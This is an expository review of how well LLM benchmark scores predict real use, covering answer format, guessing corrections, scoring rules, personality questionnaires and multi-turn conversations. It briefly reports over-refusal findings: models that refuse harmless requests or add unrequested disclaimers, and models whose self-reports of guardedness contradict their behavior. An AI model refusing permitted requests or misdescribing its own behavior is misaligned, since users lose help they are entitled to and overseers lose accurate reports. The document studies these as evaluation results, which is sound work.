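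Scores on reasoning benchmarks correlated with scores on knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with each other, which fits the general-factor results. Scores on benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated weakly or not at all. But the method could distinguish tests that measure different things, since models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on benchmarks that penalize refusing harmless ones.

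Desai and colleagues compared how much the correlation between two benchmarks rises when they share a concept and when they share a score format (multiple choice, free response with exact matching, or free response with an LLM judge). In a regression that included both, sharing a format raised the correlation by 0.275 and sharing a concept raised it by 0.138. One multiple-choice benchmark of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the free-response tests of refusal.

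Critics can use this result, but it doesn't show that lettered options are the problem. The clearest division was between tests scored by an LLM judge and all the others. When Desai and colleagues coded only that difference, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. Multiple-choice tests and free-response tests with exact matching did not separate cleanly. The LLM judges may have captured something about free text that an answer key misses, or their own preferences may have affected the scores. The benchmarks also differ in content, because nobody wrote them as matched sets, and the study left out multi-turn tasks.

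Wrong answers on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, may reflect poor reasoning instead of bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The text gives no evidence either way, so the right answer is "Not answerable". A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, and the difference in correlation was 0.15 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23). This is a problem for current audits because, according to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

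Model rankings can also differ between tests of the same narrow topic. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) reports that models at the top of a multiple-choice test on Hinduism can rank near the bottom on text-completion items about the same religion. This may be partly because the multiple-choice test covers the hierarchy of deities but not the origins of sacred texts.

### Capability and model size

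Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, so some of the agreement they found may simply reflect the models' size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate capability from size, using results on 19 reasoning tasks such as tracking shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 when Kearns predicted each model's scores from its number of parameters and correlated only what the prediction left unexplained. Size accounts for part of the agreement, but the scores still contain a good deal of other information. For a hospital comparing models of similar size, 0.48 is the more relevant figure.

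Kearns also proposed a statistical model with two layers, which can be written in simplified form as:

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

score = sum of (loading × capability) + measurement error

In the two-layer model, size affects scores only through capabilities, and each task can draw on several of them. The model uses transformed scores because raw scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as language models grow. An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores had produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variance and which Kearns takes to be largely a stand-in for size. In the two-layer model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent.

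The one broad ability probably breaks up because the scores were transformed, rather than because size was added to the model. Kearns also fitted a version with the transformed scores but without size, and its three largest factors had 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The two-layer model predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than a rival method, with a mean squared error of 1.16 against 1.47, but the difference was not statistically significant. The thesis gives an auditor reason to doubt that a single number sums up a model, but it does not yet offer a set of capabilities that clearly predicts better.

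### Better questions or a different unit of testing

Some critics would change the test format. Balepur and colleagues suggest either removing the options and comparing the model's short written answer with the answer key, or keeping the options and asking the model to justify its choice. In their example, the model is asked what heat, light and sound are all forms of. It picks "fuel" but explains that all three are forms of energy. An ordinary test would mark this wrong, but a grader who reads the explanation can give partial credit. A poor explanation for a correct choice would also reveal a gap in the model's understanding.

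This reform is attractive because models would have to write and explain, as they do for users, while scoring stayed fairly simple. Balepur and colleagues would keep plain multiple choice for testing comprehension and for tasks that consist of comparing answers, such as LLM judging. But their argument against the format also applies to part of the reform. They cite a collection of chatbot conversations in which only 6.3 per cent of queries were factual questions, so short factual answers don't cover much of what users want either.

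Other critics think a model's reply to a fixed question is the wrong unit of testing. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write deployed behavior as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is what the deployer builds around it, such as instructions, memory and search tools, and C is the setting, including users and supervisors. They imagine two clinical services that use the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Patients would get different advice, but a test of M alone would give both services the same score.

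The argument shows that a model's score cannot distinguish two deployments of that model. Defenders of multiple choice mostly claim that, within one clinic, a model with a higher score would usually serve patients better, and the argument does not settle that. Vishwarupe and colleagues themselves accept that tests of fixed replies are a useful proxy for capability.

They also tested how much a model's instructions affect its replies. They ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout under four sets of instructions, and coders rated 180 transcripts. One rating, from 0 to 2, measured how well a reply helped the user check it, for example by pointing out assumptions and uncertainties. Instructions to support checking raised Claude's average from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.33. An auditor who tested only the set-up in which Claude averaged 0.42 would have thought the two models nearly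 equal. However, Claude scored higher than GPT-4o in both set-ups, and there were only about 15 transcripts for each combination of model and instructions. The experiment didn't include multiple-choice scores, so it can't show whether they would have predicted Claude's improvement. Outside coders also reviewed 16 benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, and found none that scored this kind of help.

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) make a related case in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* about agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. They argue that a leaderboard should predict which systems will do well on new cases, and they call the correlation between old and new rankings predictive validity. They propose scoring each system by its average, minus penalties for an unstable rank on new cases and for uneven results across tasks.

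Patel and colleagues take their evidence from a competition on industrial maintenance with 149 teams. Public and hidden rankings had a correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams for planning and −0.13 across 13 teams for carrying out tasks. The second correlation has a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.64 to 0.45, and Patel and colleagues call it only suggestive. They have not tested their score at scale or compared it with results in real plants. Neither ranking measured conversation, so the competition is mainly a warning that a public ranking can fail to predict the hidden ranking in the same competition.

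### Failed prediction

Defenders can answer both groups of critics that a test need not resemble what it measures. Doctors trust a blood test if it predicts an illness, even though the test looks nothing like the illness. On this view, a critic has to show that assistants with higher multiple-choice scores do no better in conversation. Much of the evidence against the format does not show this. Bean and colleagues found that support for validity was often missing, and Vishwarupe and colleagues found gaps in what benchmarks cover. Even a 61-point drop between test and use would not change the ranking of models if every model lost the same amount.

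The reply works better for comparing assistants than for defending the audit report's sentence, "This model scored 88 per cent, so it is a reliable assistant." That sentence is a claim about one assistant's level of performance, and a 61-point drop means a prediction of that kind failed. People who rely on a score also bear a burden of proof. According to Messick, no single type of evidence is compulsory, but they need a compelling argument that the available evidence justifies how they interpret and use the score.

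The two sides also disagree about how well test scores must predict. Defenders count correlations above 0.8 between test scores and users' votes as a success. Patel and colleagues would drop their objection only if old and new rankings generally correlated at 0.85 or more. These figures come from different comparisons, but both sides could treat a correlation of 0.82 as support for their view. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, calls validity "a matter of degree, not all or none". A correlation of 0.82 may be high enough to shortlist assistants but too low to approve one that gives medical advice.

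The dispute would be easier to settle if both sides committed to predictions in advance. A fair test would compare current assistants of similar strength. With about twenty assistants, a study would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of telling a true correlation of 0.85 between multiple-choice scores and reliability in conversation from one of 0.5.

| Disputed point | Prediction if scores are a good proxy | Prediction if critics are right |
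|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Removing the options lowers scores but hardly changes the ranking | Assistants change places |
| Conversation length | Assistants with the best first answers also give the best advice after ten turns | First answers say little about advice after ten turns |
| Hedging | Assistants with good calibration on lettered questions hedge mostly where they are wrong | Calibration on the test is unrelated to hedging in free text |
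| Safety in a task | Assistants with higher scores make fewer harmful errors | Harmful errors are as common among high scorers |
| Language | The English ranking also holds in Swahili, even if every assistant does worse | The ranking changes |
| Open-ended tests | They predict real use no better than multiple choice does | They predict real use clearly better |

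## Does the answer format change what is measured?

If removing the answer options lowers every model's score by a similar amount, an auditor can still use multiple-choice scores to choose between models. If some models lose far more than others, the choice depends on the format. Researchers have tested this with factual questions and with questions about a model's preferences and habits, which have no right answer.

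### Guessing and partial knowledge

Suppose a model knows a share c of the answers on a test with k options per question, and guesses at random on the rest. Its expected score p is:

p = c + (1 − c)/k

Solving for c gives the usual correction for guessing:

c = (p − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

Corrected for guessing, a score of 70 per cent on a four-option test becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60 per cent. Out of 100 questions, the model gets 60 right without guessing and 10 of the other 40 right by luck. With ten options, the same score would become about 67 per cent.

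Correcting for lucky guesses never changes how models rank on a given test, because a higher raw score always gives a higher corrected score. So if the answer options only added lucky guesses, removing the options would lower the scores but keep the models in the same order, apart from random variation.

But a model that can't produce an answer may still be able to rule out some of the options, such as the two youngest ages in the honey question. If it could rule out two of the four options whenever it was unsure, it would guess half of those questions correctly, and a score of 70 per cent would mean that it could answer only 40 per cent of the questions without the options. A model that guessed among all four options when unsure could get the same score but do 20 points better without them. The first model's correct guesses still partly reflect useful knowledge. A parent benefits from being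 told that babies shouldn't have honey, even if the model can't state the exact age limit.

### Clues in the options

The answer options can also help a model that knows nothing about the subject. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, without the question. They trained it on the benchmark's own practice questions where these existed and otherwise on half of the test, then measured its accuracy on questions left out of training.

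| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Accuracy from the options alone (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50 | 83 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA (an expansion of GPQA) | 10 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51 |

Some clues to the right answer are easy to spot. In one MMLU-Pro biology question, the right option lists six parts of a cell and the other nine list three each. In a chemistry question, the right answer is 0, the only option without a unit. Adding more options did not solve the problem. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of four, with the extra wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. Chance accuracy fell by 15 points, but accuracy from the options alone was slightly higher than on MMLU.

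These clues undermine the correction for guessing. If a model could get 41 per cent of the questions it didn't know, a score of 70 per cent on MMLU-Pro would mean that it knew about 49 per cent of the answers, not 67. That is probably too harsh on most models, because Chandak and colleagues had trained theirs to find such clues. When they simply prompted the same model with the options, it got 23 per cent, which would mean that a model scoring 70 per cent knew about 61 per cent of the answers. They also point out that a model which can see the question may not use the clues at all. The experiment therefore shows that the clues exist, but not how much they raise a particular model's score, which an auditor would need to know to correct it.

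### Taking the options away

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching as an alternative to multiple choice. The tested model sees only the question and answers in its own words. A second language model then receives the question, the reply and the reference answer, and decides whether the two answers match. This second model only needs to recognize a paraphrase or an equivalent number, not know how to solve the problem.

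A study of which kind of test best measures what a model can produce first used MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose free-form answers a program can check exactly. It tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and measured how well each test format agreed with the program's verdicts, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Answer matching, in which another model compares the free-form answer with a reference answer, scored 0.97 even when that other model was very small, while multiple choice scored 0.26. In 85 per cent of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the program, Qwen2.5-7B got the question right with options and wrong without them.

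In this experiment, Chandak and colleagues also tried a variant of multiple choice. They showed the model each option separately, asked whether it was correct, and gave a mark only if the model accepted the right option and rejected all the others. The model scored about 50 per cent, close to the 52 per cent from answer matching, but agreement with the program was only 0.43. The two methods gave similar totals but often differed on which problems the model could solve. A test with an accurate overall score could therefore mislead a hospital that wanted to know which topics an assistant gets wrong.

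For MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, no program can check the answers, so two of the researchers graded about 800 replies on each benchmark by hand. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and multiple choice did far worse. The comparison somewhat favors answer matching, because the humans also graded by comparing each reply with a reference answer. It is good evidence that a language model can make that comparison, but it doesn't show that a matching reply would be useful to the person who asked.

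Scores on GPQA Diamond dropped by over 20 per cent when the answer options were removed, and the best models then got about 60 per cent. A model that knew 60 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest at random would score 70 per cent with four options, so lucky guesses alone can't explain the drop. The rest of it probably comes from models ruling out options and picking up clues from them.

The models' ranking changed too. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up. Some of these shifts were statistically significant. Replacing the matcher with another model produced no significant changes, so the choice of matcher is unlikely to be the cause. Chandak and colleagues suggest that some models rose because their makers had tuned them for chat. If they are right,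 multiple choice underrates models built for conversation. Newer models have since replaced all the ones named here.

Answer matching works only when a question has one correct answer that a reader could reach without seeing the options. Dropping the other questions cut the datasets by more than half and removed many of the questions on law, psychology and history. This filter would keep a question about when a baby can safely eat honey but exclude one about the best way to comfort a sick child, which a parent is at least as likely to ask.

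Across 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because the models wrote longer replies when they had options. They tended to solve the problem first, and if their answer wasn't on the list, they tried again or went through the options one by one. An auditor who reads only the probabilities of the answer letters still pays less, but gives up the model's reasoning.

### One subject in seven formats

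*EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2026), an art history benchmark, makes a similar comparison with newer models. Educators and examiners wrote its 871 questions, of which 668 came from an Italian publisher's school exercises on Renaissance painting and 203 from American exams for high-school students. The questions take seven formats: single-answer multiple choice, multiple choice with several right answers, true or false, placing words in a text, filling gaps from a word list, filling gaps without one, and finding the wrong words in a text.

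The table gives each model's score on single-answer multiple choice and its average on the other six formats, worked out from the published results.

| Model | Single-answer multiple choice (%) | Average of the other six formats (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.5 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.7 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.1 | 77.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.6 | 62.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.3 | 59.9 |
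| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview | 92.4 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 88.6 | 60.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.6 | 54.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 82.7 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 62.7 | 36.3 |
| Pixtral Large | 28.6 | 29.2 |

Spinaci and colleagues conclude that a model's multiple-choice performance does not predict how well it completes texts or places words in them, but their averages support this only for the top models. Across all twelve models, multiple-choice scores and scores on the other formats have a rank correlation of 0.95, so multiple choice separates strong models from weak ones very well. The top five models, however, are within 2.2 points of each other on multiple choice, which is too close to tell them apart, while their scores on the other formats span about 21 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash has the highest multiple-choice score but trails Gemini 3.1 Pro by 16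 points on the other formats. This is the same restriction of range as in the invented table of assistants.

Differences were much larger in individual formats than in the averages. Claude Opus 4.6 filled only 23.9 per cent of the blanks correctly when it had no word list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 6.2 per cent at finding wrong words, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.8 per cent. An auditor would not have guessed this from the multiple-choice scores, which were less than two points apart.

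The missing options are only one possible reason for these gaps. Each format had its own questions, only single-answer multiple choice included any in English, and the scoring rules differed. After adjusting for language, images and differences between models, Spinaci and colleagues found that models did better on questions with several right answers than on those with one, which they attributed to partial credit. They also found that models had lower odds of filling in a blank correctly with a word list than without one. Scoring could explain this result even if recognizing an answer is easier than producing it, because the scorer required an exact match when there was a list and accepted near matches when there wasn't. EduArt is therefore better evidence that performance depends on the type of task than that lettered options inflate scores by any particular amount.

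Balepur and colleagues propose keeping the options and asking models to justify their choices. Spinaci and colleagues also ran every question a second time, requiring an explanation of two to four sentences. On single-answer multiple choice, accuracy fell by 0.9 points on average, with changes for individual models ranging from −4.0 to +1.1 points. An auditor could therefore add explanations to this format without changing the score much. The effect was less predictable in the other formats. When models filled gaps from a word list, one lost 35 points and another gained 41.

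### Scoring a reasoned answer

The scoring method can also change a score, even when the questions, options and replies stay the same. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five small models to reason step by step through ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and then scored only the first character of each reply. Replies that opened with "Looking" or "First" got no mark, so accuracy was 72 to 88 per cent lower than with other prompts, and all five models did worse than chance.

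The researchers then repaired the scoring in two ways, without asking the models to reason again. First, a program searched each reply for phrases such as "the correct answer is". Second, the researchers added "Final answer:" to the end of the model's reasoning and made the model write one of the four letters. On average, the search recovered 93.8 per cent of the lost accuracy and the forced letter recovered 102.7 per cent. The second figure exceeds 100 because some models did slightly better after reasoning than they had with the other prompts.

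| Model | Other prompts (%) | First character (%) | Phrase search (%) | Forced letter (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.7 | 10.4 | 71.0 | 89.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2 | 18.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.3 | 12.8 | 74.8 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1 | 9.8 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.5 | 19.8 | 75.8 | 78.6 |

The ranking also depended on the scorer. Gemma had the lowest score with the other prompts and the highest under the first-character rule. Of the two repairs, the phrase search put Qwen last and the forced letter put it first. Qwen sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit, so its reply contained no concluding phrase for the program to find. Whether that should count against Qwen depends on what the score is used for. A user would have received the same unfinished reply, so the forced-letter score may overstate Qwen's reliability in conversation.

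These were small models, but the first-character rule would fail the same way for any model that explains before it answers. An auditor who keeps the full replies can at least detect the problem and rescore them.

### Questionnaires and behavior

Many audits use closed questions to examine a model's values or personality instead of its knowledge. In a typical item, the model rates how strongly it agrees with a statement such as "I am quick to express an opinion". These items have no correct answer, so the score is useful only if it predicts what the model does when a user asks for something else.

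Studies of models that are now obsolete already suggested that the answer format changes what is measured. *Fake Alignment* (2023) found that several models answered open-ended safety questions well but did badly when they had to pick the safe option from a list. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues gave models a popular political questionnaire. The answers changed when the models no longer had to choose a listed option, and changed again when they wrote open-ended replies.

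*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared eight openly available models' answers to personality questionnaires with how likely the models were to give various value-laden replies to ordinary user queries. On the questionnaires, each model gave similar answers to items about the same trait, which researchers often take as a sign of a stable disposition. The models' reply likelihoods were not consistent in this way. Telling the models to play a person from a certain demographic group shifted their questionnaire answers much as answers differ among real people, but had no such effect on their replies to users.

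The mismatch could arise because psychologists wrote these questionnaires for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested that explanation with 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers were highly consistent and fell into five groups, including how guarded and how wordy a model claimed to be. The models also replied to 20 ordinary prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies for the same five qualities.

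On average, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated at only 0.09 with the human ratings (95 per cent interval −0.07 to 0.18). *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gives a correlation of about 0.47 between people's behavior and their answers to a questionnaire about specific intended actions. The human ratings in Contreras's study were too noisy to allow a perfect correlation, but one of 0.55 or more could still have appeared. The clearest failure was on guardedness, the trait on which human raters and LLM judges agreed most, where the models' own answers correlated at −0.14 with the human ratings. The correlation for wordiness was higher, at 0.40, but with 25 models even that could be chance.

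Contreras also found that format mattered within the questionnaire. Some items asked for agreement on a five-point scale, and others described a situation with four possible responses. Both kinds of item covered the same tendencies, but the models' rankings on one kind were unrelated to their rankings on the other. The study is a single-author preprint and used only 20 prompts. Even so, it suggests that highly consistent scores are very weak evidence that a questionnaire predicts behavior.

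Google researchers reached a similar result by turning 155 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into 2,262 scenarios in which a user asks for advice (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*). In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. The model replied in its own words, and an LLM judge decided which of two actions the reply recommended.

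All 25 models described themselves as low on impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The researchers used only scenarios on which people disagreed, so the models were not simply following an obvious social norm. Even when people were almost evenly divided, a model gave the same recommendation more than 90 per cent of the time on average. The models therefore had stable tendencies that the questionnaire did not detect.

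The two scales measure different things, so an average above 50 per cent on one and below the midpoint on the other is not in itself a contradiction. The stronger evidence is that a model's questionnaire score often failed to predict how it ranked against other models in the scenarios. In a summary for Google's research site that is more cautious than the full paper, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) write that settling the debate over questionnaires was beyond the scope of their work.

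These studies don't show that listed options are the problem, because they changed the subject of the question along with the format. The questions moved from how a model describes itself to how it helps a user. Taubenfeld and colleagues even named both courses of action in their scenarios and instructed the models to commit to one, which is closer to a two-option question than to open-ended dialogue. A fairer test of format would present the same case once with listed options and once without.

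### Ratings and unprompted advice

Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, ran such a test on mental-health advice. They wrote 19 short cases, each in the words of a clinician, a caregiver and a patient, and collected 35,055 free-text replies from 41 models. Some prompts asked what the model would recommend, while others asked whether it would recommend any medications, therapies, procedures or apps. In a separate arm, they gave 29 of the models the same cases and a long list of treatments to rate from −3 (clearly wrong or harmful) to +3 (an excellent first choice).

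In this study, the closed format predicted the open one fairly well. For each case and type of treatment, Flathers and colleagues compared how highly the models rated each option with how often they recommended it in open replies. The rank correlation was positive in all 76 comparisons, with a median of 0.57. The models rarely recommended anything they rated poorly. Only eight of the 239 options that appeared in at least 5 per cent of open replies had an average rating below zero.

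This doesn't contradict the questionnaire studies, because the correlations measure different things. Flathers and colleagues compared treatments within a case and found that models tend to name the treatments they rate well. Contreras and the Google researchers compared models and found that a model's description of itself is of little use for predicting how it will differ from the others. An auditor can therefore learn something from ratings about what assistants will recommend for insomnia, but the same ratings may not reveal which assistant gives unusual advice.

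A good rating also doesn't mean that a model will mention the treatment. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the US regulator has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked about medication, models recommended it in 91 per cent of replies to clinicians and 79 per cent of replies to patients. When asked an open question about what to do, they recommended it in 92 and 18 per cent. Twenty of the rated models never suggested it to patients in reply to the open question, yet gave it an average rating of +2.2 for patients. The fall from 79 to 18 per cent can't be explained by the patient's version often describing symptoms without naming the condition, because the case description was the same for both questions. The models may have withheld the drug out of sensible caution about naming a stimulant to a stranger, or they may have failed to produce it without a prompt about medication. The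 audit takes no position on what the right advice would have been.

Flathers and colleagues warn that the two arms are not fully comparable, because the ratings covered only first choices, while the free-text replies often included treatments to try later. Models recommended the antipsychotics aripiprazole and risperidone in about a quarter of replies to the open question about obsessive-compulsive disorder, despite average ratings of −0.3 and −0.4. But 291 of the 293 replies that mentioned these drugs presented them as an addition to another treatment or as an option for patients who had only partly responded. The rating scale had no place for "only if the first drug doesn't work well enough", a condition that is a large part of the advice in conversation.

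### Levels and rankings

Answer format changes both models' scores and their rankings, but the evidence for changed scores is stronger. The change in scores varies too much between models and tasks to correct with a formula, and multiple choice doesn't always raise scores. GPT-5, for example, did better on Haznitrama and colleagues' pattern puzzles without options, and the models in *Fake Alignment* did worse on multiple choice than on open questions. So an auditor can't treat a multiple-choice score as an upper limit on a model's free-text score.

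Rankings on factual questions stay much the same across answer formats when the models differ widely in strength. In EduArt, multiple choice alone is enough to show that GPT-5.5 knows more art history than GPT-5.4 Nano. Among the leading models, changing the format can change which one ranks first. It would make sense to use multiple choice to eliminate weak candidates and then ask the remaining few the same questions without options. Multiple choice is much less useful for personality and values, since questionnaire scores have so far been poor at ranking even a wide range of models by their behavior.

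## Does a single answer predict a long conversation?

Even without answer options, a test question is still one complete question that the model answers once. But the parent in the honey example leaves out her child's age, objects to the advice and adds details later. To measure how this affects a model's performance, researchers have had people, or language models playing people, discuss ordinary test questions with the model over several messages.

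### Test questions asked by people

Chang and colleagues recruited 650 people in the United States for their main study and gave them MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement. Each participant answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. About half went straight to the chatbot, while the others first tried each of the nine questions on their own. Participants earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer. The interface blocked copying and pasting, so they had to put the questions in their own words. The researchers also gave each model the same questions directly, with the answer options, 50 times each.

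Both models are from 2024, so their scores are out of date. The design is still useful because it uses the same multiple-choice questions in the test and in conversations with real people. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The "together" columns cover participants who used the chatbot from the start.

| Subject | GPT-4o alone | Its users alone | Together | Llama alone | Its users alone | Together |
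|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Elementary mathematics | 99 | 78 | 92 | 88 | 81 | 86 |
| High-school mathematics | 85 | 41 | 70 | 64 | 45 | 62 |
| College mathematics | 73 | 28 | 52 | 41 | 40 | 46 |
| Conceptual physics | 97 | 55 | 84 | 62 | 46 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 72 | 73 | 79 | 49 | 79 | 72 |

GPT-4o's users did better with it than without it in every subject, but in four of the five they did worse than GPT-4o alone. Llama's users scored close to or above Llama alone. GPT-4o's average lead over Llama therefore shrank from 25 percentage points to 9 when people used the models, and to 5 among participants who had tried the questions first. A buyer who saw only the 25-point lead might pay for the larger model and get much less benefit than expected.

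The test also poorly predicted which questions users would get wrong. Across questions, the correlation between a model's accuracy when it answered alone and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. The correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if both had come from the same distribution.

One reason a single answer may not predict a conversation is that only 34 per cent of the conversations Chang and colleagues studied resembled the benchmark, where the user restated the question almost exactly, the model answered it and the user submitted that answer. They also looked at more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o always got right when tested alone. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36 per cent of these, so most of the failures did not come from users ignoring good advice. It gave no clear answer in 43 per cent and a wrong one in 21 per cent.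 Users often asked a related but ambiguous question, for instance by leaving out a number that a mathematics problem needed. An assistant that asked for the missing number might have prevented some of these failures.

### A task in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on missing information. The researchers split complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. In one school mathematics problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60 for a fight with his sister. Given all this at once, a model can work out that he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

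In the conversational version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready. The hourly rate, the target and the melting come later, with at most one new piece of information per message. GPT-4o mini plays the user, choosing the next piece and rewording it to fit the conversation. Nobody tells the tested model that more information is coming. A program marks each full answer the model gives, and the conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out. On tasks marked simply right or wrong, the model therefore gets several attempts in conversation but only one when it receives the complete instruction.

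Splitting an instruction could also damage it, so Laban and colleagues ran a control that put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. Scores on the list averaged 95.1 per cent of those on the original, so rewording explains little of the lower scores in conversation. They also read 200 simulated conversations and found that the simulator's errors hurt the tested model in about 2 per cent of them.

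The experiment covered 15 models and 600 instructions for six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, issuing commands to software tools, solving school mathematics problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. Each model attempted every instruction ten times in each format. None of the tasks was multiple-choice, so the absence of answer options can't explain the results.

Every model scored lower in conversation than on the complete instruction, on every task. The drop averaged 39 per cent of a model's score on the complete instruction. GPT-4.1, one of the best models in the experiment, fell from an average of 76 to 49 across the six tasks. On database queries alone, it fell from 93 to 46.

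The length of the conversation mattered little. For 31 of the instructions, Laban and colleagues varied the number of pieces from two to eight. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini already did much worse with two pieces, and further splitting made no major difference. In another experiment, the same models translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, and their scores didn't fall. Each sentence can be translated as it arrives, whereas learning that snowballs melt, or learning the child's age in the honey conversation, changes the whole answer.

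### Aptitude and unreliability

An average can fall because a model has lost the ability to do some tasks or because it now does them only some of the time. Laban and colleagues separate the two by repeating each task. They define aptitude (A) as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on the same instruction, and unreliability (U) as the distance between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

A = P90

U = P90 − P10

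They then average both over all instructions. Unreliability in this sense is narrower than being unreliable in practice, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an unreliability of zero.

Suppose an assistant attempts five tasks ten times each and scores 100 for a success and 0 for a failure. When it gets complete instructions, it always succeeds on four tasks and always fails on the fifth. The table shows two ways its average could halve in conversation.

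| Situation | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete instructions: four tasks always right, one always wrong | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Conversation: two tasks always right, three always wrong | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Conversation: four tasks right in five of ten runs, one always wrong | 40 | 80 | 80 |

In the last row, the assistant's best runs are as good as before, so a user who gets a bad result might benefit from starting again. Starting again would not help in the middle row.

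The real models were closer to the last row. Their aptitude fell by 16 per cent on average, while their unreliability rose by 112 per cent, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same task. The more capable models were also more reliable when given complete instructions, but in conversation all the models were about equally unreliable.

The measures somewhat favor this conclusion. On the four tasks marked right or wrong, two successes in ten runs are enough to put the 90th percentile at 100. A model whose chance of success fell from 100 to 20 per cent would keep its full aptitude score, although most users would say it had got worse at the task. The experiment shows that models could often still reach the right answer, but it doesn't show that they were nearly as good as before.

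Laban and colleagues also tried to remove the variation by setting the temperature to zero. For GPT-4o with complete instructions, this cut unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. In conversation, unreliability was still about 30, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Models can vary slightly even at that setting, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

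### Newer models

Several of those 15 models date from 2024, and all now have successors. In September 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues tested eight models on 414 of the same split tasks (*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*). Average accuracy was 91.7 per cent when the models received the complete instruction at once and 55.4 per cent when they received it in pieces. The table averages the published results for four of the newest models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

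| Task | Complete instruction (%) | In pieces (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Python functions | 97.5 | 93.8 |
| School mathematics | 96.4 | 67.7 |
| Commands to software tools | 93.5 | 41.8 |
| Database queries | 95.1 | 40.9 |

The problem has almost disappeared in programming, perhaps because companies have trained recent models for long coding sessions. It persists in other tasks, although the size of the drop on database queries is open to doubt. Five quite different models all scored 42 or 43 per cent on those queries, possibly because something in the split tasks or their marking caps the score. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model overall, got the best score in conversation on commands to software tools, which is also odd. Chen and colleagues marked only the final reply, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2025.

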